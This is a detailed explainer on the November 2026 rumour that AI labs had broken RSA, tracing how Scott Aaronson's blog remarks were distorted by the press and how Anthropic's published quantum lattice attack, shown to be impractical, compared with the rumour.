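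Real results in this field can easily have four such details. Five days later, when Aaronson was free to discuss Anthropic's lattice result, he described a quasipolynomial quantum algorithm that solves structured lattice problems and is apparently impractical to run. Someone who forgot the word "quantum" would make it sound like a possible threat to systems in use today. Someone who remembered only that it concerned "the hard problem behind encryption" might assume that this meant factoring, and "quasipolynomial" is easily shortened to "polynomial". Those three changes turn the lattice result into the "Factoring in P" rumour. There is no public evidence that the rumour began this way, but it could have done so without anyone making anything up.

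The version of the rumour that BigGo Finance reported also left unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic had made the discovery. Anyone who had heard about the result from a person involved would normally know which company that person worked for. If the story lost even this detail as it was passed on, there is little reason to trust the harder ones, such as what the algorithm solved and how fast it ran.

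Conflicting reports can still support the general claim. Suppose Aaronson had heard about three different results, each with a 50% chance of being real. If the reports were independent, the chance that at least one result was real would be 87.5%, even though he couldn't rely on any particular one. "One or more" is the natural way to state such a conclusion. But if all three stories came from a single report, and the results were either all real or all not, the chance would be only 50%.

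### Sources that share an origin

The weight that "multiple reliable sources" deserves depends on whether the sources learned of the result separately. In an example with invented numbers, the claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A new report is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies those odds by 5.

One such report multiplies the odds by 5, raising them from 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) to 5 to 4 (56%). A second, independent report multiplies them by 5 again, to 25 to 4 (86%). But if both people heard the story from the same third person, the odds stay at 5 to 4, because the second report would have matched the first whether or not the third person was right.

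Even the possibility of a shared origin removes most of the second report's value. Suppose a source would report the result half the time if it existed and a tenth of the time if it didn't, which gives the factor of 5, and there is an even chance that two sources share an origin. Two matching reports then multiply the odds by about 6.8, much closer to the 5 for one report than to the 25 for two independent ones. They raise the chance that the result exists from 20% to only 63%. Sources that share an origin are much more likely to give matching reports, so the match is itself evidence that they share one.

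People who pass on a claim honestly can still create this problem. If one employee tells three professors about a result and each of them tells Aaronson, he has three reliable sources for one person's account. Honest professors wouldn't invent anything, but the employee could still be mistaken. A briefing can have the same effect on a larger scale. Aaronson later mentioned that Anthropic had briefed many cryptographers before it published the lattice paper. Anyone who heard about the result from ten of them would still have been relying on Anthropic's description. Their reports would be good evidence that Anthropic believed it had a result, but repetition wouldn't make the result more likely to be correct.

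Aaronson could also have been hearing a rumour he had helped start. Thousands of people could have read the October report on his blog and concluded, as Birch did, that OpenAI was hiding something. If some of them told friends that a lab "apparently" had a break, the story could have reached Aaronson in November as news. He knew the people he was speaking to and may well have ruled this out, but his readers could not check.

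The same doubt applies to Curran and Nayebi. Both spoke after Aaronson had apparently mentioned factoring, and neither is known to have said where their information came from. Curran's ten-day estimate is the best evidence that they weren't just repeating Aaronson's comment, because it dates the rumours to well before he made it. But Curran and Aaronson could both have heard a single story that started in mid-November, so the estimate doesn't show that their information had separate origins. A message dated before 24 November would be stronger evidence, particularly if it contained a correct detail that Aaronson never gave.

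Part of what Curran said was also inference. Curran argued that the two companies' recent mathematical results were so alike that if one had a certain algorithm, the other very likely had it too. This had some basis, since Aaronson had noted that the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared to use similar techniques, and he credited both companies with refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the argument is not evidence that either company had a factoring algorithm. If listeners repeated Curran's conclusion without the reasoning, it would sound like a second report, about the other lab.

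### Existence and factoring

The starting odds matter as much as the number of sources, and they were very different for the two claims. When Aaronson wrote his post, it was already likely that some lab had an important unpublished result in cryptanalysis. Anthropic had said in July that it was auditing more schemes, and its models had become much better at mathematics since then. A polynomial-time factoring method was much less likely, because it would be a specific discovery that decades of effort had failed to produce and that may not be possible. The table below applies the same hypothetical reports to three different starting odds.

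| Chance before any report | After one report, or two from one origin | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 56% | 86% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |

Someone who began 80% confident that something existed could reasonably be "virtually certain" after two independent reports, and close to it even if the reports shared an origin. But a person who gave fast factoring a 1% chance would still think it unlikely after hearing about it from two independent people. Aaronson's confidence that something existed is therefore consistent with his reluctance to describe it. These numbers are only illustrative, and someone who thought AI had made fast factoring much more plausible would start and end with a higher probability.

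Aaronson had another reason to take his sources seriously. On 27 November he wrote that many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had proved correct. That record is relevant, but he didn't say how many rumours had been wrong, and people tend to remember the ones that came true. The earlier rumours were also about mathematics, where the labs were publishing almost daily and could soon confirm a true story. A company might hold back a dangerous cryptographic result for much longer, so false rumours about one could circulate uncorrected.

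Leaks from the labs were plausible. According to BigGo Finance, the news outlet Axios reported around the same time that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were advancing rapidly, citing more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. When that many people are talking, a real discovery is hard to keep secret, but someone is also more likely to overhear part of a conversation about one and guess the rest.

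The public could not test Aaronson's claim on the day he posted it. The Defiant found no public confirmation of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm at either lab, and BigGo Finance reported that neither lab had commented. A published result could confirm the claim, but it was hard to see what could disprove it, since he had set no deadline. He also hadn't identified the lab or the system, so a company could deny a specific rumour about RSA without contradicting him.

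## 25 to 30 November: how the press reported the claim

Aaronson's post gave reporters a striking quotation but did not say which system the results affected, which lab held them or when they would appear. Within five days other people had supplied answers to all three questions. Most articles retold the blog post or one another, and only a few included comments made to a reporter.

### The first day

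The cryptocurrency press reported the claim first. Three hours after the post, The Defiant accurately reported that Aaronson had qualified the factoring rumours. About four hours later, BigGo Finance published an article that now opens with Aaronson, "citing multiple sources", saying that OpenAI or Anthropic may have found a fast way to factor. This opening combined his two statements and presented the factoring rumour with a confidence he had expressed only about an unspecified result. Wisevoter dates the factoring remark to 24 November and places it among the reader comments, which supports the view that it came before the post.

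Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, published its article on 26 November. It quotes the blog post and shows no sign of an interview. People often describe the remarks as something Aaronson told Cointelegraph, which makes them sound like a second statement, made to a reporter.

BigGo Finance also carried the most technical of the early doubts, from Charles Guillemet of the wallet maker Ledger. He was commenting on Google's six papers, which he thought had set off the rumour. Wisevoter reports that he put the real-world impact of the discrete logarithm paper on elliptic-curve cryptography at "exactly zero". Ledger has an interest in keeping its customers calm, since their wallets depend on elliptic curves, but anyone can check his point against the paper. His point doesn't settle what OpenAI or Anthropic held. Guillemet had argued only that one set of published papers was harmless, but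 BigGo Finance's headline described the Google paper and industry experts as moving to "cool the frenzy", and a reader could easily have concluded that he had refuted Aaronson.

Christopher Smith, whose company Quantus works on post-quantum cryptography, also disputed the factoring rumour. According to Wisevoter, he said there was no proof that anyone could solve factoring or discrete logarithms efficiently. Fear of a break in RSA would probably help his business, so his caution deserves some credit. But he was in effect saying only that nobody had published a method.

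*Nature* covered the story on the same day as Cointelegraph, in an article by Davide Castelvecchi. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft online tracker of the rumour, gives the article's headline as "Has AI just cracked Internet encryption? Rumoured 'bombshell' stuns scientists". Tangermann cites the article to explain the fear, which was that a lab had an algorithm that could solve the problems behind public-key cryptography far more efficiently. The headline's question mark and the word "rumoured" signal doubt. However, Aaronson had not named "Internet encryption" as a target, and "cracked" suggests a practical break, although he hadn't said whether anyone could run the method.

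### The Guardian and "a few months"

On Saturday 28 November, The Guardian published the article that brought the claim international coverage. Outlets in Pakistan, Israel and Greece ran their own versions that morning, within four and a half hours of one another. The Greek version, iefimerida.gr's *Guardian* (2026), has a headline about experts who fear a secret AI discovery that would leave banks and governments exposed.

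Aaronson does seem to have spoken to The Guardian. The Israeli version, ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* ("The breakthroughs and the dramatic fear", 2026), separates what he "told The Guardian" from what he "wrote this week", which is the blog passage. According to ynet, he told The Guardian that there were "well-founded rumours" of AI models making breakthroughs on decades-old mathematical problems connected with encryption. Only the words "well-founded rumours" are in quotation marks, so the description of the problems may be the newspaper's own.

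If ynet is right, the interview added little to the claim. "Well-founded rumours" is weaker than "virtually certain", and it still doesn't identify a system or a lab. The interview does show that Aaronson was willing to repeat the claim to a national newspaper three days after writing that he didn't want to spread unverified rumours.

The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026), from Pakistan, doesn't name The Guardian as its source but closely matches ynet's account of the article. The small differences make the claim stronger. ynet says the models made breakthroughs on the old problems, while The News International says they solved them. It also reports that "several researchers" had heard "well-attested rumours" of algorithms that break public-key cryptography in polynomial time, which is a broader claim than fast factoring.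 These researchers may not be new witnesses. "Well-attested rumours" is also a fair translation of the Hebrew phrase that ynet attributes to Aaronson, so he may be one of them, and the others may have heard the story from the same people.

The deadline changed more than any other detail as the story spread. Aaronson's post contains no date. According to ynet, The Guardian reported that the labs' discoveries could undermine a cornerstone of bank and government security within a few months, and attributed this assessment to leading experts, including Aaronson. The News International also attributes it to leading experts. A day later, Faisal (2026), in *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns*, quoted the words "in as soon as a few months" and attributed them to Aaronson alone. The Guardian's deadline, as ynet relays it, was for damage to security, while Faisal's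 was for a relevant result to "surface", which could simply mean that someone publishes a paper.

Aaronson may have used the phrase in the interview, but the pattern of attributions makes it more likely that a reporter wrote it to summarise several conversations and that Faisal took it for a quotation. Either way, it would be wrong to cite it as part of the blog post. The rest of Faisal's headline warns that banks "may have months, not years", and the article adds that the Bank of England was telling banks to upgrade their codes. Authorities had been urging that for years because of quantum computers, so the advice isn't evidence that the Bank knew of an AI discovery.

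On 27 November, Aaronson wrote that the breakthrough he had specific information about would not put any deployed cryptosystem in imminent danger. The News International left this out of its article the next day. It included his warning that he was much less confident about the nature of the results, but placed it below an opening that mentions the possible extinction of humanity. America 2.0 and Wisevoter reported the remark about deployed cryptosystems on 28 November, though Wisevoter attributed it to "other cryptographers" in one paragraph and to Aaronson in another.

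### What the other experts said

The other experts did not claim to have any inside information and were reasoning from the mathematics that the labs had already published. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said that AI had plainly shown it could do interesting mathematics and that "it's no longer clear where the limit is". His point is a good reason to take the rumour seriously, but it would apply equally to a rumour about any other famous problem.

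The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy went further on BBC Radio 4. He asked why nobody was talking about the problem that protects electronic secrets, and said some people suspected that the labs had "already solved it" and that everyone was keeping quiet because the implications were so large. Birch had drawn the same inference from silence in October, and silence was still weak evidence. The labs had not been entirely silent either, since Anthropic had published attacks in July and Google DeepMind had reported on 1,024-bit RSA in November.

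Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey offered the most reassurance, saying that discoveries were unlikely to "undo encryption by the end of the week". The News International introduced this as a denial that AI could solve the underlying problems in polynomial time, which is a stronger claim than his words support. His statement would still be true if a lab had found a polynomial-time method that was too slow to run, or one that would take months to turn into working software.

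ynet's summary also quotes an expert, whom it doesn't name there, as saying that people need to be ready for something to appear suddenly. According to ynet, The Guardian spelled out what that could involve: intelligence agencies, governments, banks and companies might have to replace the foundations of their communications at short notice or risk exposing sensitive information. This advice holds up better than most of the coverage, because it doesn't depend on the rumour. An organisation that can replace its cryptography quickly is safer whether the next attack comes from an AI lab, a quantum computer or a university.

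### From "bombshells" to RSA-2048

Over the weekend, Elon Musk said on X that he too was hearing "from a few people" that an AI lab might have cracked RSA. Tangermann specifies that he meant RSA-2048. Adding a key length changed the rumour from a theoretical break, which might have left every existing key safe, to a practical one. Aaronson had claimed neither kind of break. Musk's remark is weak support for the rumour, because by then it had been in the news for at least two days and anyone might have heard it from a few people.

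America 2.0 also found versions of the claim in which a lab had proved P = NP, which would give fast methods for a very wide range of problems, including factoring. The labs' proofs of 23 November were about an algebraic statement related to the opposite, P ≠ NP.

America 2.0 rated the evidence for a break of RSA as "low", the bottom of a four-step scale. The second step requires a lab to publish a method or make a statement. The third requires either a method checked by outside cryptographers or a repeatable demonstration on a key of meaningful size, and the top step requires breaks of full-size keys that others can repeat. Repetition of the rumour doesn't affect the rating. The tracker found no named source for the claim, but traced it to speculation in October and then to anonymous posts in November that preceded Aaronson's. This fits Curran's recollection that the claim had been circulating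 for a while.

On 30 November, Reuters reported that Germany's national cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. In the headline of Tangermann's *Futurism* article, this became a warning from the agency that RSA "may have been cracked". The headline made the agency's response to a rumour look like confirmation, but the agency would look into a claim like this even if it thought the claim was probably false.

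*MIT Technology Review* also published an explainer that day. As Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays it, the explainer correctly reported that Aaronson had first posted about "bombshells" relevant to cryptanalysis, and that the story then "coalesced" into a rumour about factoring. However, it named Anthropic and OpenAI as the labs in his claim, whereas the cryptography passage has only "the AI labs". It also explained that the 270-digit factoring record had not involved a new algorithm.

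The explainer apparently judged the rumour "probably" credible while acknowledging that there was no evidence beyond rumours. Both phrases come from Barlark's *Scott Aaronson Is Virtually Certain. The Evidence Is Not Available* (2026), a mocking column written by an AI model, which treats them as a contradiction. But people can reasonably believe a report because of who is making it and what the labs have recently achieved, even if nobody has published anything they could check. They can't work out from such a report whether their own bank is at risk.

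Barlark also lists the explainer's reasons for calm, some stronger than others. One is that even a polynomial-time algorithm might take thousands of years on the best supercomputer. That would be true of the imaginary n^20 method but not of the n^5 one, and nobody who knew only the rumour could tell which a real algorithm would resemble. Another is that nobody would devote such a machine "to crack into your Instagram DMs", which is much more reassuring for most individuals than for banks and governments.

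A third reason is that much web traffic has moved to post-quantum key exchange, and iMessage and WhatsApp don't rely on RSA. Many conversations would therefore stay unreadable even to someone with a factoring method. But websites also use signatures to prove their identity, and these have been slower to change. Someone who could factor a site's RSA key could impersonate the site to new visitors, even if the key exchange was sound. Barlark seems to have recognised that the protection was uneven, since the explainer also mentions hospital networks, critical infrastructure and air traffic control as systems that are hard to modernise.

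### Headlines compared with the post

| Outlet | What it published | How it differs from the post of 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| BigGo Finance | Aaronson, citing multiple sources, said that a lab may have a fast factoring method | Attaches his sources to a rumour he did not vouch for |
| *Nature* | A rumoured "bombshell" may have cracked internet encryption | Adds a target and suggests a practical break |
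| ZeroHedge | Labs are hiding results that could shatter encryption worldwide | Adds deliberate concealment and a worldwide effect |
| EconoTimes | Aaronson rejects the factoring rumour | Turns a refusal to vouch into a denial |
| ynet | Labs are sitting on a bomb that will cause global chaos | Adds a certain and catastrophic outcome |
| Faisal | Banks may have months, not years | Adds a deadline |

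The ynet headline closes its quotation marks after the word "bomb", so the reference to global chaos is the editors' addition. The article itself says only that the discoveries might undermine security. The headline also uses the ordinary Hebrew word for a bomb, whereas the English word "bombshell" usually means startling news and doesn't imply harm.

ZeroHedge's version has some basis in the post, because "in that area" could mean algorithms that break deployed cryptosystems. The News International's quotation replaces the phrase with "[in cryptography]", the milder reading and probably the right one. But neither reading supports "hiding", since Aaronson had not said why the labs hadn't published.

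EconoTimes erred in the opposite direction. Its headline said that Aaronson "rejects" the factoring rumour, which implies he had grounds to believe it false, and he hadn't claimed any. His remark of 27 November gives the headline some support, since it plays down the immediate danger. However, the remark concerned the one result he had specific information about, and a factoring method too slow to run would also pose no imminent danger. Wisevoter also reports him arguing that it would be astonishing luck if public-key cryptography came through the recent advances untouched, so he had not ruled out a discovery about factoring. The Defiant had used a better verb, "qualifies", on the first day.

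A reader also told Aaronson that the New York Post had misquoted him, but the complaint doesn't establish what the newspaper got wrong.

Stanisland Magazine's *Tech Security* (2026) blamed the press for misinterpreting and sensationalising Aaronson's comments. That criticism is fair for the headlines about chaos and deadlines, but it understates Aaronson's part in the factoring story, because he had apparently repeated that rumour in public the day before the post. Reporters who connected the rumour with the post didn't invent the link, but they were careless about which of the two claims he believed.

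The amount of coverage also made the claim look better supported than it was. On 30 November Newsroom America published a summary of the *MIT Technology Review* explainer, then about an hour and a half later a second article that opens with much the same account in its own voice. Someone searching for the story would have found three articles and might have taken them for three independent reports. In October, Birch had cited unnamed sources in reporting that companies were quietly testing their models on cryptographic protocols. Wisevoter's timeline similarly lists that testing as an event that happened.

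### The companies' silence

Wisevoter reported that neither company had confirmed or denied anything by 28 November, and Newsroom America reported early on the afternoon of 30 November that both had yet to comment. Denying a false rumour about RSA would have been easy and would have calmed many people. It would also have set an awkward precedent, because a company that denies every false rumour reveals the true ones when it declines to comment. Silence was therefore sensible whether or not a lab had anything to hide, so reporters could learn almost nothing from it.

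There was no official statement to report, so people studied what employees posted. On Sunday 29 November Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer behind the RSA-896 record, shared a link to a page on CIRG's website for a statement the group had not yet published. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan described a "steady stream of speculation on social media" about AI labs breaking cryptography. According to Barlark, Weis then clarified that CIRG had no official link to Anthropic and that his post wasn't an announcement of anything.

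On Monday Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption. The sources didn't say whether the discovery posed an immediate threat or whether anyone could easily adapt it for practical use. Newsroom America quoted a cryptographer who called the forthcoming paper "very significant" but said it didn't threaten RSA. People who had read Weis's link as a hint were right that an announcement was coming, but most had expected it to be about a different cryptosystem.

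## 27 to 30 November: the lattice result Aaronson had heard about

Aaronson told his readers roughly what to expect three days before Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement. On 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, he published *Every call*, an imaginary telephone conversation with Rich Midwit of the "Snake-in-the-Grass Financial Newsletter". Midwit interrupts the holiday dinner to ask whether AI labs have broken RSA. He confuses the algebraic class VNP with a VPN, and eventually asks which cryptocurrencies to buy and which to dump. Aaronson offers him 25 cents, an allusion to a story in which Euclid orders a slave to give a coin to a student who asks what he will gain from geometry.

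Among the jokes, Aaronson wrote that he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis. He said it would not put any deployed cryptosystem in imminent danger, and that he couldn't say more on the record. He had also heard endless rumours about what else the labs might have, including breaks that would be dangerous if real. He took these rumours seriously but had no "specific, actionable information" about them.

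On 25 November Aaronson was almost sure that something existed but much less sure what it was. Two days later he said that one result was major and theoretical, that it would not endanger anyone soon, and that a lab was about to publish it. He had written on the 25th that he would remain unsure until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab, so one of those things had probably happened by the 27th, though he didn't say which. He doesn't seem to have read the paper, because on 30 November he was still waiting for its release to learn how the algorithm worked.

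The new statement was also much easier to test. If the labs had published no cryptanalysis by the new year, or had published a working attack on bank encryption, his readers would have known that his information was bad. Aaronson also told worried readers, as he had not in the first post, that the result he could vouch for was harmless in the short term and that the frightening possibilities were all still rumours.

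### A title hidden in a hash

The paper's subject came out through a social media stunt. On the evening of Sunday 29 November, US time, Charles Hoskinson, founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title on X. Aaronson at first described him as one of the many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed. In the later wording, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson instead calls him "a cryptocurrency executive" and doesn't mention a briefing. Hoskinson may therefore have learned the title from someone other than Anthropic.

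A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text, or to find two texts that share a string. An author can therefore post the string today and reveal the text next week, and anyone can recompute the string to confirm that the author had the text when posting it. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and it is supposed to bind the author to one text and keep that text hidden until it is revealed.

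A plain hash binds well, but it hides a text only if nobody can guess it. Anyone can hash as many candidate titles as they like and check whether any of the strings match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a title's wording could vary in ten places, with ten plausible options for each. That makes ten billion titles, which one modern graphics card can hash within seconds. The usual remedy is to attach a long random number to the text before hashing, and to reveal both later. With 128 random bits, a machine making ten billion attempts a second would need about 10^21 years to try every number, even if its owner knew the title.

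Michael DeBono recovered the title without breaking the hash function. He used two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, and did it "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be", as Aaronson put it. X numbers its posts by time, and the numbers of Hoskinson's post and DeBono's show that they were less than eleven hours apart. The guess had to be exact, down to the hyphens and capitals, but titles in theoretical computer science are formulaic and people were already speculating about lattices. A wrong guess had practically no chance of matching. The match therefore proved that Hoskinson had known the title, though not that the theorem behind it was true.

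The title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank*, then names a particular algebraic family. A specialist could learn from it most of what Aaronson had left out on 25 November: the attack's target (which was unrelated to RSA), the kind of computer it needed and roughly how its running time grew.

The news reached the general press more slowly. On Monday morning Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who created the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, wrote that he had seen the paper. According to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026), he believed the result had come entirely from prompting Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter, who expected an announcement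 as soon as that day, but Reuters could not determine exactly what the problem was. Tangermann's *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (2026) relayed a *WIRED* report that the announcement seemed to concern lattices, not RSA.

### Aaronson's description of the result

With the title public, Aaronson published *Now It Can Be Told* at 12:17 pm Texas time on Monday, a few hours before Anthropic released anything. He assumed the result was correct and wrote that Anthropic's AI had discovered a quasipolynomial-time quantum algorithm for the structured lattice problems RingLWE and ModuleLWE, and that people could no longer consider them hard for quantum computers.

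He called this a huge development in cryptanalysis but gave three reasons it was not an imminent danger. The attack needs a quantum computer on a scale that nobody has yet. Its constants were apparently so large that it would be impractical even on a machine that could run Shor's algorithm. And systems based on ModuleLWE apparently aren't used alone.

The attack's enormous computing requirements are the strongest of the three reasons, because as long as nobody reduces them, they protect both recorded messages and live traffic. Aaronson warned that constants "can be and very often are improved". Hybrid use helps least, since anyone running the attack would already have a quantum computer.

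Aaronson expected cryptographers to fall back on generic lattice problems, such as plain LWE, which were "apparently still standing". Schemes based on these problems need larger keys. FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE and which NIST considered but did not choose, has public keys of 9,616 bytes at its lowest security level, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512. Aaronson recalled asking at the time why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and said he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

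He wrote that NIST finalised its standards in 2022, but NIST only chose the schemes that year. It published ML-KEM and ML-DSA as finished standards in August 2024. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because NIST committed itself to structured lattices when it chose the schemes.

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic released four papers later that Monday, along with proofs that the program Lean can check. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes the accompanying page, which credits the discoveries to "an internal research Claude model", and adds that AI models also wrote the formal proofs. One paper contains the quantum attack, and the other three, according to Martin, contain results that support the security of lattice cryptography.

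Anthropic said in its announcement, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), that the results have no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". It had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat to widely used schemes. Newsroom America reported that Anthropic still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

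Anthropic had shared the results with several members of CIRG, the panel of 21 cryptographers, on 16 November. Aaronson didn't see why the company had waited two weeks instead of releasing the paper once rumours began, given that nobody was in immediate danger. One possible reason is that the theorem doesn't establish what computing resources the attack would need against a real key. CIRG had to estimate that separately, after using AI models to help optimise the attack. If Anthropic had published on 16 November, people would have read that a quantum algorithm had beaten the problem underlying the new standards, with no outside estimate of the resources it would need in practice.

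CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. An MIT cryptographer told reporters that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", which if anything understates the difficulty. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms. If each one had performed a million billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be less than 10^83, whereas 2^1000 is about 10^301.

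NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2^128 possible keys. The new attack would have to become more than 2^870 times faster to reach that level. For comparison, Anthropic's July attack on HAWK-256 was an improvement by a factor of 2^26. Making the new attack a trillion trillion (about 2^80) times faster would leave every deployed key as safe as before. CIRG expects researchers to improve the lattice attack soon, but doesn't know whether their improvements will make the real standards any easier to break.

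### Degree and rank

Newsroom America also reports that the new algorithm beats older methods only for very large keys. This is true in one sense, but it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that larger ML-KEM keys are more exposed. A module lattice can grow in degree, n, which is the size of each algebraically structured block, or in rank, k, which is the number of blocks. According to CIRG, the attack's running time is n^(poly(k) log n), ignoring some smaller factors, where poly(k) is a fixed polynomial in k. This is quasipolynomial in n if k stays the same, but adding blocks rapidly increases the running time because k is in the exponent.

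Larger versions of ML-KEM have more blocks, but n is always 256. ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 have two, three and four blocks, and the number in each name is n times the number of blocks, k. The table below compares two made-up attacks. The older one takes 2^(nk/4) steps, which depends only on the total size of the lattice, nk. The newer one has the general form of Anthropic's, with k^2 as the polynomial, and takes n^(k^2 log2 n) steps. Neither column estimates the steps a real attack would need, and at n = 256 and k = 2 a real attack would need far more than the newer column suggests.

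| Degree n | Rank k | Total size n × k | Imaginary older attack | Imaginary newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 512 | 2^128 | 2^256 |
| 512 | 2 | 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^324 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^484 |
| 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |
| 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^16,384 |

With two blocks, the newer attack overtakes the older one as the blocks grow, and at n = 2,048 it is already better by a factor of 2^540. CIRG had this kind of growth in mind when it wrote that the standards' quantum security would increase much more slowly than previously believed if designers scaled them up in a certain way. When designers add more blocks of the same size, as in ML-KEM, the newer attack falls further behind. CIRG's advice to use the highest security level that an application can support therefore makes sense against this attack as well as the older ones.

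After the release, Aaronson added to his post that the attack is quasipolynomial for any fixed rank, but that its running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. He wrote that the effect on encryption based on RingLWE and ModuleLWE might strongly depend on whether anyone can improve this. His original statement that the two problems were no longer hard for quantum computers was too broad, even as a statement about how the running time grows, because it omitted the condition "of Small Rank" that appeared in the leaked title.

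This narrows the apparent disagreement between Aaronson and Ryan, who reviewed the papers for the security firm Trail of Bits. Even in theory, Anthropic had shown only that one way of enlarging a structured lattice adds far less protection than experts had believed, and ML-KEM's designers happened to enlarge it the other way.

### How specialists received it

The cryptographers who commented agreed about the practical effect and differed mainly about how much attention the result deserved. Kobeissi called it very significant, while a News Wire headline has a University of Auckland cryptographer calling it over-hyped. That criticism is fair to the week of speculation about RSA before the release, but an over-hyped result can still matter. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, published in the trade publication CyberScoop, Otto (2026) wrote that the research only slightly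 weakened the mathematics behind the two standards. "Slightly" is an awkward compromise, because the research made no key in use easier to break but had a large effect on what theorists believe about structured lattices.

Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured. CIRG took this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. This evidence has the same limits as the evidence from decades of failed human attempts, because how much a failure proves depends on how hard someone tried. CIRG therefore asked the labs to report which systems had resisted attack, what they had tried and how much effort they had spent on each.

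A footnote to CIRG's statement mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices, which use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks run on ordinary computers, while Anthropic's needs a quantum computer. But their running time is only slightly less than exponential, so they are much weaker in theory than Anthropic's quasipolynomial attack. CIRG was careful to describe the two as separate. A reader who knew only that AI had produced "a new attack on lattices" could easily mistake them for a single fast attack that runs on ordinary computers, which neither company has published.

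Specialists still advised against delaying the move to post-quantum systems. CIRG pointed out that an attacker would need far fewer quantum resources to break the older systems than to run the new attack, so anyone who stayed with RSA for fear of the new attack would be choosing the weaker protection. Eight technology companies also backed the move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. However, CIRG wanted NIST to standardise more public-key systems with different foundations, even less efficient ones, so that users have alternatives if structured lattices fail.

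By 6 December, then, the public had the papers, machine-checkable proofs and an outside assessment of the attack's cost.

### What the release confirmed

On 25 November Aaronson had claimed that the labs held at least one undisclosed "bombshell" in cryptanalysis. By then Anthropic had had the lattice result for at least nine days without publishing it. A theoretical computer scientist would call a quasipolynomial quantum attack on the problem behind the main post-quantum standards a "bombshell", even with the condition on rank. The core of his claim was therefore true when he made it. His more detailed statement of 27 November was also accurate, since a lab published a major theoretical result three days later and it put no deployed cryptosystem in imminent danger.

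The release did not show that the labs already had algorithms that break systems in use, which was the more alarming reading of Aaronson's first post. It also did not fulfil his forecast that AI would find such algorithms. Anthropic's attack does not come close to breaking ML-KEM, which is in use.

The result is also not "Factoring in P", because it concerns a different problem, needs a quantum computer, and runs in quasipolynomial time at best. Even a much improved version would not help anyone factor an RSA key on an ordinary computer.

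The release makes the factoring rumour less likely to be true, because it offers another explanation for much of what people had been hearing. CIRG's date of 16 November fits Andrew Curran's recollection that the rumours were about ten days old when Aaronson's remarks spread, and Martin's estimate that they had been building for two weeks by 1 December. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rumours like these had a 5% chance of arising if no lab had found anything, and an 80% chance if one had learned to factor quickly. Someone who gave fast factoring a 1% chance before hearing the rumours would then raise it to about 14%. But if a lattice result known to many cryptographers had a 60% chance of producing the same rumours alone, and a 90% chance alongside a factoring method, the 1% would rise only to about 1.5%.

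This reasoning applies only to rumours that could have started with the lattice result. Aaronson had separated out the more dangerous rumours on 27 November, and he kept them separate after the title leaked. On 30 November he wrote that he had no specific information about anything the labs might hold that threatened current encryption, only a huge number of rumours "whose chain of custody I can't trace". He said he couldn't entirely dismiss them at a time when AI was doing decades of mathematical research in weeks.

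## The dispute over repeating unverified claims

Aaronson was attacked for hinting at Anthropic's lattice paper in the five days before it was published. In his post of 30 November, he wrote that hundreds of people on social media had called him an irresponsible rumour-monger, a bullshitter or worse. One man demanded that the University of Texas fire him, arguing that only a quantum computer could threaten cryptography. The attack on SIKE showed that this is wrong, and the man was an investor in the quantum computing company D-Wave. Another man responded by asking a chatbot whether Aaronson was Jewish.

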